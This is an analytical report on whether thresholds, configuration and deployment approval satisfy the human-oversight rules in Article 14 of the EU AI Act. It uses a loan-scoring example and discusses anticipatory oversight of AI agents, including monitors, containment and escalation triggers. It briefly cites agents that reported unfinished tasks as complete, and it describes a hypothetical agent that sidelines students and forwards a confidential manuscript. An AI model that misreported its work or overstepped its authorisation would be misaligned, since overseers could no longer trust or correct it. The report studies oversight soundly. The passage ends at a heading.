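# Configuration, thresholds and deployment approval as human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

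## Article 14 and the settings chosen before an AI system is used

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Article 6 and Annexes I and III define which systems are high-risk. Annex I concerns AI in products that other EU legislation already regulates, and Annex III lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

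People exercise much of their control over such systems before the systems are used. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score applications for consumer loans by estimating the probability that each applicant will default. Some months ago, before the system scored anyone, the bank's risk committee decided to refuse applicants with a score above 0.20, to use the system only for loans under a certain amount, and to go live in March. When an application arrives today, software compares the score with 0.20 and sends a letter. No employee reads the file, but the committee's earlier decisions determine much of how the system treats the applicant.

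Whether the committee's choice of settings counts as human oversight under Article 14 depends on how the article is read. One possible reading is that choosing the limits within which a system may act is itself a way of overseeing it. A stricter reading is that somebody must be able to act on individual outputs, for example by looking at one applicant's score and setting it aside. An intermediate view is that the committee's choices count only if somebody also supervises the system once it is running.

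Lending is a convenient test case because the Act plainly covers it. Point 5(b) of Annex III lists AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or to establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a score that supports decisions on consumer credit or mortgages as a standard example. (The draft leaves out systems that score only companies, and also loans that the Commission does not regard as essential, such as travel loans.)

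The bank cannot avoid Article 14 by putting a loan officer between the score and the decision, though the officer may be one means of complying with it. According to the same European Commission draft, classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and human involvement does not change that purpose. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, and a person's role can help show that a system's task is that narrow. But a provider cannot qualify for the exemption merely by requiring human involvement, and it is closed to systems that profile people, which a system for scoring individual borrowers will nearly always do.

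The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as the person or organisation that builds an AI system or commissions one, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. If the bank buys its scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own use and puts it into service under its own name is both.

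### What Article 14 asks of providers

Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop systems, including suitable human-machine interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use" (consolidated wording of July 2026, European Commission's *Article 14* page). When the software company delivers the loan system, a person at the bank must already be able to see what it is doing and act on it. A scoring engine that processed applications and issued refusals with no screen, no record and no means of stopping it would almost certainly fail this test, even if someone had chosen its threshold carefully.

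Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system for its intended purpose and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies especially to risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements in the same part of the Act, such as those on data quality and accuracy. For a loan system, the obvious risks are that applicants face discrimination or are excluded from credit they need. Article 14(2) is not concerned with the bank's own credit losses.

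Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows which facts drove a score or a hard cap on the size of loan the software will approve. It can also, or instead, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained employee review every refusal close to the threshold. In either case, the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market or into service. The bank, as deployer, learns of the measure from the provider's instructions for use, which Article 13(3)(d) requires to describe the oversight measures.

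Article 14(4) is the most detailed paragraph. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) They can understand what the system can and cannot do, and can monitor its operation well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. An analyst at the bank might know that the provider trained the system mostly on salaried borrowers, and would notice if refusals of self-employed applicants doubled in a month.
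- (b) They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what an automated system produces. A loan officer who has seen three hundred sensible scores in a row is apt to stop questioning them.
- (c) They can interpret the output correctly. If the scores are sound, 0.25 means that about one in four applicants with that score would default. It does not mean that the applicant in front of the loan officer is a bad payer.
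- (d) They can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Here the loan officer approves someone whom the system would have refused.
- (e) They can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the bank, a safe state might be one in which new applications wait in a queue for staff.

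The list of five abilities does not include choosing a threshold or approving a deployment. Abilities (c) and (d) concern outputs, and (a) and (e) concern the running system. It is debatable how much the words "as appropriate and proportionate" loosen the list, and whether every overseer needs every ability. The provider clearly has to make the abilities available, but whether anybody at the bank exercises them depends on the deployer.

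Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people, each with the necessary competence, training and authority, have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It is the only place where Article 14 explicitly requires case-level review, meaning that a person examines an individual output before anyone acts on it, and it does not cover credit scoring.

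### What Article 26(2) adds for deployers

Article 26(2), as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The bank must therefore assign the task to specific people who know enough to do it and have the power to act on what they find. A junior clerk who can see the scores but needs three signatures to depart from one would probably lack the necessary authority.

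Article 26(2) settles what kind of person oversees the system without settling when that person acts. The loan officer who reads files could meet the description. So could the analyst who watches refusal rates, and so could the head of credit risk who chose the threshold. Article 26(3) adds that deployers remain free to organise their own resources and activities when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. A bank that wanted to name its head of credit risk as the overseer would find nothing in Article 26(2) taken alone to prevent it, and would have to look to Article 14 to learn whether the arrangement was enough. (Deployers also have duties of monitoring, record-keeping and information, which raise questions of their own.)

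The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a credit agency that deploys a scoring system and shares the scores with another company, which decides whether to grant the loan. The system is still high-risk, because the deployer need not be the company that uses the score for its decision. The agency must assign overseers under Article 26(2), but the lender presumably decides which score is too high. The person who picks the threshold would then work for a company that the draft does not describe as the deployer. A court might treat the lender as a second deployer. If it did not, the choice with the most effect on applicants would fall outside the oversight that Article 26(2) requires.

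### When these rules apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were due to apply in stages, the last by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to its recitals, technical standards were late and member states were behind in setting up the bodies and procedures for assessing high-risk systems. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the loan system, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same two dates.

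For a high-risk system placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that started using its loan system in 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. It could probably also argue that moving the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 doesn't change the system's design, since the same software produces the same scores. That would be slightly odd, because the new threshold might change the outcome for more applicants than a technical redesign would, but the wording "significant changes in their designs" gives the bank a reasonable case.

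The amended Article 96 provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, including both articles that matter here. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described guidelines on the high-risk requirements as forthcoming. The draft also states that such guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Any reading of Article 14 is provisional, because the Court will not be able to judge a bank under it before December 2027, and probably not for some time after that.

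### In the loop, on the loop, in command

People who write about human oversight often use three labels that do not appear in Article 14. Human-in-the-loop means a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect, as when a loan officer confirms every refusal. Human-on-the-loop means the system decides by itself while a person watches and can step in. Human-in-command means a person controls whether, when and how an organisation uses the system, and can decide to stop using it.

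Usage varies, and the boundaries between the labels are unclear. Human-in-the-loop corresponds fairly well to case-level review. Human-on-the-loop is close to system-level supervision, in which a person watches how a running system behaves overall and can correct or stop it without seeing every output. The bank's risk committee fits best under human-in-command, but only partly, because being in command suggests a continuing power to change one's mind. A committee that chose a threshold in January and has not looked at the system since has made one decision but is not fully in command. The labels are therefore of limited help with a legal question, and it is more useful to look at what people decide in advance.

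### Four things people decide in advance

In this report, "advance settings" covers four kinds of decision: configuration, decision thresholds, scope of use and deployment approval. "In advance" means before the system handles a given case, even if the system has already launched. If the bank lowers its threshold in June, it has set the threshold in advance for everyone who applies in July.

Configuration is the choice of how the system operates, including which data it reads, which functions are switched on, what it records, and whether a score merely appears on an employee's screen or triggers a letter without anyone's involvement. The provider and deployer usually share this decision. The provider determines what is adjustable and sets the default values, and the deployer's technical staff choose among the remaining options. The provider may also set some limits that nobody can change.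 According to *Recital 73*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of one of the explanatory recitals that precede the Act's articles, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in operational constraints that the system itself cannot override. A cap on loan size that the software cannot exceed would be one such constraint.

The same recital also calls for the system to be responsive to the human operator, so it combines the built-in limit with a person who can still direct the system. This combination matters because the recital is the closest the Act comes to describing a limit set in advance as part of human oversight.

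A decision threshold is the score at which the treatment of a case changes, for example from approval to refusal. It is a configurable value that determines, more directly than any other setting, how many people get each result. In lending, someone at the lender is best placed to choose it, because the right value depends on how much the lender loses when a borrower defaults and how much it earns when one repays. A provider may suggest a value, but a deployer that accepts it without thinking has in effect let the provider decide.

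The scope of use determines which products and applicants the system handles, and for what purpose. The provider sets the outer limit through the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions for use, the sales materials and the technical documentation. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with those instructions. The deployer can set a narrower scope. If the provider offers the system for all consumer loans, the bank may still confine it to loans under 10,000 euros, or to people who already have an account there, and send all other applications to a loan officer.

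Deployment approval is a responsible person's decision to let the system go into use on stated conditions. It sets the date when use starts and what would end it. The bank might approve its loan system for six months, on condition that a named manager compares defaults with predictions every quarter and withdraws the system if they differ too much. In a large organisation, a senior manager or a committee normally makes this decision, often on advice from people who did not build or buy the system. The provider makes a comparable decision when it releases the product, since the system must meet the high-risk requirements from then on. The provider approves the product for many customers, but only the deployer can approve its use on these particular applicants.

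The four settings differ in how directly they affect an individual outcome. An applicant whom the bank refuses at a score of 0.22 would have got the loan had the threshold been 0.25, so one can trace the refusal to the choice of threshold and to whoever made it. The refusal also depended on the approval that let the system start in March, since without it there would have been no score, but one cannot trace the refusal to that approval in the same way. If any setting chosen in advance counts as human oversight of what happens to applicants, the threshold is the strongest candidate, and it is also the one whose effects can be quantified.

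### What a threshold decides

Suppose, using invented figures, that a borrower who defaults costs the bank L = 4,000 euros, and that refusing a customer who would have repaid costs it G = 1,000 euros in lost profit. Suppose also that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 25 per cent of applicants with a score of 0.25 would default, and likewise for every other score.

Take an applicant with probability of default p. If the bank lends, it can expect to lose p × L. If it refuses, it can expect to lose (1 − p) × G, because with probability 1 − p it has turned away a good customer. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

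p × L > (1 − p) × G, which rearranges to p > G / (G + L).

With these figures the threshold is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.20. At that threshold, the bank turns down people who are four times as likely to repay as to default, because one default wipes out the profit on four good loans.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 1,000 would default and 9,000 would repay. At a threshold of 0.20, the bank refuses 700 people who would default and 1,200 who would repay. At 0.30, it refuses 500 who would default and 600 who would repay. Raising the threshold therefore halves the number of people wrongly refused but adds 200 defaults. The bank loses 800,000 euros on those defaults and gains 600,000 from the additional customers who repay, so it is 200,000 euros worse off, as expected when it moves away from the threshold given by the formula.

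The bank could also use both values. It would approve everyone below 0.20, refuse everyone above 0.30, and send the applicants between the two to a loan officer. This range between two thresholds is a review band. It contains 800 people, of whom 200 would default and 600 would repay. At 15 minutes each, they take 200 hours of a loan officer's time. (Reviewing all 10,000 applicants would take 2,500 hours.) What the bank gets for the 200 hours depends on how good the loan officer is:

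| Rule | Future defaulters refused | Good customers refused | Defaults among approved loans | Cost to the bank, before staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse above 0.20 | 700 | 1,200 | 300 | €2.4 million |
| Refuse above 0.30 | 500 | 600 | 500 | €2.6 million |
| Review band, reviewer always right | 700 | 600 | 300 | €1.8 million |
| Review band, reviewer tosses a coin | 600 | 900 | 400 | €2.5 million |

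A perfect reviewer saves the bank 600,000 euros compared with the best single threshold, and approves loans for 600 people who would otherwise have been refused. A reviewer who chooses at random leaves the bank slightly worse off than refusing the whole band. A quarter of the people in the band would default. Under the formula, review pays for itself, leaving wages aside, only if fewer than a fifth of those the loan officer approves default. To achieve that, the officer needs information that the score does not already reflect. No real reviewer is perfect, so the true figure lies between the last two rows, or below both if the reviewer is worse than chance.

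Even with the review band, most outcomes still depend on the thresholds alone. The bank approves 8,100 people and refuses 1,100 without anyone reading their files. Six hundred of the 1,100 would have repaid, but the loan officer never sees their applications because whoever set the upper limit at 0.30 excluded them from review. A review band provides case-level review, but only for the cases selected by thresholds set in advance.

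L and G are both costs to the bank, so the formula also omits the harm to a person who is refused a loan they would have repaid. If the bank valued that harm at 1,000 euros and added it to G, the threshold would rise to 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33. Article 14(2) is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a threshold that someone chose purely to maximise profit is a weak candidate for human oversight, even if they chose it carefully. It would be a better candidate if they had taken the refused applicants into account. Both approaches may produce the same number, so an inspector would need to see the reasons for it.

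The threshold also depends on the scores being calibrated. Suppose the system overstates the risk for people who have recently moved to the country, so that only 15 per cent of those who score 0.25 default. The 0.20 threshold then excludes applicants who would qualify if the formula used their true probability of default. A loan officer looking at one such file sees a score of 0.25 and a thin credit history, and nothing looks wrong. The error shows up only when somebody compares scores with repayments across hundreds of borrowers, group by group. This is difficult because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to infer this from the applicants it approved, or lend to a few it would normally turn away.

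Other mistakes are invisible to the committee. If a clerk has typed an applicant's monthly income into the field for annual income, her score will be far too high. No choice of threshold can correct this for her, and she appears in the bank's statistics only as one of 1,900 refusals. A loan officer with the applicant's payslip could spot the error in a minute.

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many people the bank will wrongly refuse without knowing who they are, while a case reviewer sees each person but not the rate of wrongful refusals. By moving the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30, the committee spares 600 good customers a refusal in a single afternoon. To achieve the same result, a loan officer would have to review all 1,900 refusals, which would take 475 hours at 15 minutes each, and correctly identify all 600 good customers.

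## The view that limits set in advance are a form of oversight

The simplest reason to count the committee's choice of threshold as human oversight is that it affects many applicants. If oversight is supposed to reduce harm to applicants, it would be odd to count the loan officer who rescues one good customer but not the committee that spares 600. People who take this view can also point to EU policy documents from before the AI Act, which described limits set at the design stage as a form of human oversight. A more recent argument is that some AI systems now act so often that nobody could review everything they do.

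### Design-stage limits in EU policy before the Act

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, include human agency and oversight among their seven requirements. The group named human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve it. It defined human-on-the-loop more broadly than many people do now, to include "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system" as well as monitoring of the system's operation. It defined human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which it considered "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases.

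The expert group therefore accepted that people can oversee a system without examining every output, and it placed some of their work in the design stage. But its definition combines design with monitoring, so a bank whose committee picks a threshold and never checks the results would meet only half of it.

The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI included limits set in advance among its four examples of human oversight. It said that people could exercise oversight "in the design phase, by imposing operational constraints on the AI system". For example, a driverless car might stop operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable, or always keep a certain distance from the vehicle ahead. In the other three examples, a person must validate an output before it takes effect, as with the rejection of an application for social security benefits; can review an output after it takes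 effect, as with the rejection of a credit card application; or monitors a running system and can deactivate it, as with a stop button in a driverless car. The Commission noted that the right type and degree of oversight would depend on a system's intended use and its effects on people.

This is the clearest official support for the view, since nobody needs to be watching when the car stops in fog. But it helps the bank less than one might expect, because the Commission's lending example, the credit card, involves human review of the individual rejection. The fog rule also differs from a threshold of 0.20 in that it keeps the car from acting where it is likely to be wrong, whereas the threshold determines what happens to applicants whom the system has scored normally. The bank's nearest equivalent to the fog rule would be a setting that stops the software from scoring anyone with less than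 a year of credit history and passes the file to staff.

The four examples do not appear in Article 14, but the idea of a design-stage constraint remains in recital 73, which refers to built-in constraints. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy, the recital also calls for people to be able to ensure that a system's impacts are addressed over its lifecycle, which extends beyond the moment when an output appears. The summary at the top of the European Commission's Article 14 page also mentions built-in safeguards in connection with oversight measures.

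These texts still leave it unclear whether a constraint can replace a human overseer. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis on the Polish legal website In Principle, includes built-in constraints among the functions that further human oversight, but describes them as guaranteeing that the system responds to human intervention. If that is right, the constraint is there to keep the system responsive to people, and someone still has to oversee it.

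### The argument from AI agents

A scoring system produces one output per applicant, which gives a person an obvious point to step in, but not every AI system has such a point. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that break a goal into steps, use tools such as email and databases, carry out intermediate steps without asking for approval each time, and adjust their plans based on the results. The Act has no separate category for agents, so they are high-risk if their use falls within Article 6, like any other AI system. For example, an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment. According to the paper, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that works on implementing the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

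In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend advance limits for AI agents. They call their proposal anticipatory oversight. Before the agent acts, a person sets limits on what it may do, then revises them after inspecting what it did. Baum and Laux had already used the term in a taxonomy of human involvement.

Baum and colleagues' main example is a secretary agent that manages the professional correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. They call the group leader the principal, meaning the person who delegates the work.

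They argue that she cannot oversee the agent adequately just by reacting to what it does. If she approved each action at, say, 40 items an hour, she would face 320 decisions in an eight-hour day. At a minute each, these would take her more than five hours, and she might as well answer the mail herself. If she instead left the agent alone and reviewed its overall pattern from time to time, the harm would already have happened by the time she could see a pattern, and a review of aggregates would be too coarse to capture what she cares about.

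In the example, the agent declines a number of meetings over a week, each for a respectable reason: the slot is taken, the requester is unfamiliar, or the topic is marginal. A disproportionate number of those requests come from students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked the time. The group leader considers mentoring central to her role and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she could review any one of the declined meetings and find nothing wrong.

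That last point makes the argument strong because it does not assume that reviewers are tired or careless. The loan officer who looked at a recent immigrant's file was in the same position. Examining individual outputs is the wrong way to look for some kinds of harm.

However, the argument is narrower than the view it supports. A personal secretary agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it. The recruitment agent is a better test, since it could reject candidates with career breaks in emails that are each defensible on their own. The bank's scoring system is not an agent, and reviewing its refusals individually is expensive but feasible. Baum and colleagues describe reactive oversight of such systems as empirically fragile, and claim structural limits only for agents.

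### What the principal writes down

The proposal borrows from older accounts of how people control work they no longer do themselves. In engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control for automated machinery, the supervisor plans a task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary and learns for the next time. As automation increases, it gets harder to monitor the work without defeating the purpose of automating it, so more of the supervisor's influence has to come from planning and teaching beforehand and from learning afterwards. A manager who delegates a complex task similarly agrees goals and limits at the start and judges the results at the end.

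An employee absorbs an organisation's unwritten expectations, and a manager can ask her whether she understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues do not think a principal can rely on either with an AI agent, so the principal must spell out more, in particular what philosophers call distal reasons. These are plans, values and commitments that are remote from any single action. For example, a self-driving car might brake and merge impeccably and still not follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. In the sense Baum and colleagues adopt, a system "tracks" a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different.

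The principal sets out these reasons in a normative agenda, a documented specification of the conditions under which she is willing to delegate. An agenda for a real deployment typically has four kinds of content, which often overlap. The examples here are partly invented:

- **Purposes** are the goals the agent should pursue, and their order of priority when they conflict. The secretary agent should keep the group leader's correspondence moving, but answering collaborators comes before answering the press.
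- **Authorisation boundaries** determine which actions, tools, data and contacts are within the agent's remit. It may propose meeting times to anyone but may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- **Considerations** are the values and commitments that the agent should weigh when no rule settles a case, such as the group leader's commitment to mentoring.
- **Escalation triggers** are the conditions under which the agent must stop and hand a matter to a person. They can depend on uncertainty, novelty, high stakes, or signs that its behaviour is drifting over time.

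Most of this has a counterpart among the bank's advance settings. Purposes and boundaries together resemble the scope of use, and the review band is an escalation trigger. Only the considerations are missing. The committee may have thought about how a wrongful refusal harms the applicant, but the software receives only the number the committee set.

Baum and colleagues regard an agenda as mere intent if no available mechanism makes the agent responsive to it. They list three kinds of mechanism: alignment, which shapes how the agent responds to reasons; internal containment, such as a gate that restricts its use of certain tools; and external containment, such as a monitor that detects uncertainty and calls in a person. The possibility that an agent won't follow its agenda is a serious concern. Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which they cite, catalogued eleven kinds of failure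 in a live test, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. The bank's threshold is much more dependable, since comparing two numbers leaves little room for misunderstanding.

### Specification, runtime and inspection

Baum and colleagues describe a three-phase cycle in which the principal is supposed to keep revising the agenda. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda and may test a draft on simulated cases before the agent handles real ones. At runtime, the agent acts within the agenda. In the inspection phase, she reviews what the agent did, ideally with input from the people affected, and revises the agenda before the next round.

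When the group leader first inspects the agent's decisions, she sees a week of declined students. She realises that mentoring mattered more to her than the written agenda implied, and adds a line giving supervision requests priority over media requests. She may also find cases in which the agent had to choose between considerations she had not ranked, or in which a student or collaborator has good grounds to object. Some checks happen during a working session, when the agent flags an action before taking it. Others happen at the end of a day or week, or when the principal's role changes.

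Baum and colleagues classify all of this as oversight at runtime, which they distinguish from design reviews and audits. They define an agent's runtime as starting when the principal formulates the task and its constraints. This definition supports treating limits set in advance as oversight under Article 14(1), which concerns the period when a system is in use. The argument is convincing for a group leader who rewrites her instructions every Friday, and for a bank that changes its threshold in June after looking at the figures for May, but much less convincing for a limit that a provider fixed before selling the system and that the deployer cannot change.

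The example also shows a weakness in setting limits in advance. Students missed their meetings in the first week because the group leader had not thought of mentoring when she wrote the agenda. She found the mistake by looking back over a pattern, the kind of review that was supposed to be too coarse and too late. The agenda still improves on a review of aggregates alone, because it gives her a written standard for judging the pattern and lets her make a correction that applies to every later request. But the improvement starts only in the second week, and if she had set her limits once and never looked again, the agent would have kept turning students away.

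### Three demands on the system

A principal can run this cycle only if the technology allows it. Baum and colleagues therefore set three design demands, which they call articulability, inspectability and modifiability.

Articulability means that the principal can express the agenda as reasons that have exceptions and that can outweigh one another. The group leader's agent may decline unsolicited media requests by default, but the default gives way if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. No agenda can list every such exception in advance, so it should also show which questions she has left open. A system that reduces everything to a closed list of rules, or hides the reasons behind an opaque optimisation target, fails this demand even if it handles each case correctly. By that standard a bare threshold fails too, since the number comes without its reasons. (The demand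 is for agents, and a scoring engine has no use for reasons, but the people who inspect it do.)

Inspectability requires that the principal can compare the agent's actions with the agenda. The system has to keep enough of the reasoning behind each action, and group actions so that drift across many of them is visible. The records must also be manageable for a person, so a million machine-readable justifications that nobody can read would not be enough.

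Modifiability requires that people can revise one consideration at a time, and that each revision reaches the running system reliably and soon enough for the next inspection to cover behaviour under the revised agenda. If every change in the priority of student meetings meant retraining the whole model, the cycle of inspection and revision would stall. Thresholds meet this requirement very well, since an employee can change one in a minute.

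If a high-risk agent cannot meet the demands, Baum and colleagues would defer its deployment rather than relax them. They think current agents probably don't meet them in any non-trivial sense. They leave open whether deploying such an agent anyway would breach Article 14, because Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the answer will vary from case to case. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude, on legal grounds, that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

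So the argument from agents gives little support to a company that wants to run a high-risk agent without reviewing its actions. Its proponents start from the fact that nobody can review every action, and they conclude that many of these agents should not be deployed yet, although one could instead infer that the law must accept something less than review.

### How well the demands match Article 14(4)

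Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. They match their demands to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4), though some of the matches are better than others.

Inspectability corresponds to (a), the ability to understand and monitor the system. It works well for monitoring. The run of declined students is unexpected performance that appears only across many actions, and readable records let the group leader find it. She can learn less from the records about the agent's limits, because last week's log does not show how the agent would handle a kind of message it has not yet received. She would need test results from the provider for that.

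They pair articulability with (c), the ability to interpret the output correctly, though they claim only that it "facilitates" this. The connection is loose, because articulability concerns what the principal can put into the system and (c) concerns what the system produces. A clear agenda does help her interpret the agent's work. If the agent reports that it declined a meeting as low priority, she can look up what counts as low priority. But a record of the bank's values doesn't help a loan officer who wants to know what a score of 0.25 means or which facts produced it. Inspectability would serve (c) better, because it requires the system to keep its reasoning.

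For (d) and (e), the proposal relies on modifiability together with the mechanisms that stop the agent or hand a matter to a person. Ability (e) is the power to intervene or stop the system, and a monitor that freezes the agent when it tries to send a confidential file provides part of it. But the overseers themselves must have this ability, so the group leader must also be able to stop the agent when no trigger has fired. The proposal doesn't prevent this, and a stop button is usually easy to add.

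Ability (d) causes more difficulty, because overseers must be able to set an output aside "in any particular situation". An escalation trigger lets them do this only in situations that its author foresaw. If the agenda requires the agent to ask the group leader before it declines a student, she can approve or reject that decision in the particular case, which is what (d) describes. The agenda had no such trigger in the first week, and nobody asked the group leader.

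Many triggers also depend on signals from the system itself. If the applicant whose monthly income a clerk entered as her annual income scores 0.60, far above the review band, her file never reaches a loan officer. The error that makes human review necessary also moves her score outside the band that would trigger it. A trigger based on uncertainty will catch cases in which the system's confidence is low but miss errors it makes with high confidence.

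A trigger written beforehand therefore can't satisfy (d) on its own. Arguably, though, (d) requires only that a person be able to reverse an output, not that the system prompt her to do so. The group leader seems to have that ability for meetings, even without a trigger, if she can open the agent's sent messages whenever she likes and reinstate a meeting. But in another of the paper's examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents, each time for a plausible reason. She can't take the manuscript back, so she would need a chance to act before the agent sends it.

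Even where the reply succeeds, it does so because she has power over an individual output. Modifiability does not give her that power, because rewriting the agenda changes how the agent handles next week's requests and leaves this week's students without their meetings.

None of this contradicts Baum and colleagues, who present anticipatory oversight as a complement to reactive oversight, not a substitute for it. They connect the two through escalation triggers, which specify in advance when a person should step in. A provider that cited them to justify a high-risk system with adjustable settings but no means of override would be misusing their argument.

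Baum and colleagues do not match any demand to (b), awareness of automation bias. This is a gap, because inspection means reading an automated system's output, including its own account of why it acted as it did. After ten weeks of sensible-looking logs, the group leader may well skim the eleventh week's. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that attention fades during monitoring, and they list as a question for future research at what point overseers lose vigilance as the volume of records grows.

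### Documented settings and the illusion of control

An agenda, an inspection schedule and a trail of revisions all give the appearance of control, whether or not anyone exercises it. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They cite empirical work by Faas and colleagues on how having a person in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions that the person did not really control, and they accept that their own proposal runs the same risk. A company could meet every quarter, approve the same settings and satisfy its regulator without affecting anything the system does. (The loan officer who confirms each refusal in ten seconds leaves an equally tidy record, so the objection does not favour case-level review.)

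They reply in part that the design demands make an empty exercise recognisable. An agenda that contains reasons and exceptions is visibly different from a compliance form, and comparing the agent's conduct with that agenda is visibly different from merely filing the logs.

Baum and colleagues also rely on an account of responsibility they call strict moral answerability. If the agent causes a harm that the principal's role obliged her to guard against, she must explain and justify herself to the people affected, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen that particular harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that nobody can be answerable without an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal had such an opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. The group leader must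 therefore answer for the pattern of declined students even if she held all the scheduled inspections, but she is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

This account fits a single person better than an organisation. Baum and colleagues say that it needs further work before it can cover several people who share oversight, or a principal that is an institution. The bank's risk committee is arguably both. A wrongly refused applicant might therefore find it hard to tell which person owes her an explanation for the 0.20 limit.

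They concede that their safeguards do not prevent the illusion, and claim only that one can identify it when it occurs. Even identifying it depends on who checks and how. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts effective human oversight, which traditional compliance tests cannot easily address, with requirements such as documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, which authorities can check against standards and quality thresholds. An inspector with a checklist would confirm only that the agenda and the inspection records exist.

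The definition of tracking suggests a harder test. If the agent follows the agenda, changing the agenda should change what the agent does. An inspector could ask the group leader to raise the priority of supervision, run the same week's requests through the agent again, and count how many students get a meeting. At the bank, the inspector could ask when the committee last moved the threshold and what evidence would lead it to do so again. A committee that has confirmed 0.20 for eight quarters in a row without looking at any repayment figures would have a complete file, but it would not be exercising anticipatory oversight, because Baum and colleagues expressly exclude people who merely treat the task as a formality.

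## The view that a person must be able to act on individual outputs

The bank's risk committee could study repayment figures every quarter and carefully adjust its threshold without ever looking at anyone's score. On a stricter reading of Article 14, that would be good risk management but not enough for human oversight, because someone must also be able to act on the result in an individual case.

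### What abilities (c) and (d) presuppose

Article 14(4)(c) covers the ability to interpret the system's output correctly. The committee chose 0.20 before the system had produced any outputs. Its members needed to know what scores mean in general, but that knowledge falls more naturally under (a), which covers the system's capacities and limitations. In the wording on the European Commission's website, (c) also mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available". This suggests that (c) is meant for someone looking at a particular result, such as a loan officer whose screen shows that a short credit history accounts for most of an applicant's score.

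Article 14(4)(d) gives the stricter reading more support. Overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Someone who only configures the system or approves its deployment acts before there is any output to reverse, and changing a threshold later does not undo past refusals.

A defender of advance settings could point to the words about not using the system, since the committee might decide in advance that staff will handle applications from people who have recently moved to the country. But such a rule, like an escalation trigger, covers only situations its author foresaw, and nobody would think to write one for the woman whose monthly income a clerk entered as her annual income.

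Article 14(4)(d) may require only that a loan officer be able to reverse any refusal. The conclusion that she must see every output also depends on the assumption that a power to reverse outputs is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anything to reverse. That assumption seems right when there is no time to find out, but less so when a refused applicant can phone the bank the next morning.

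### Outputs that nobody can undo

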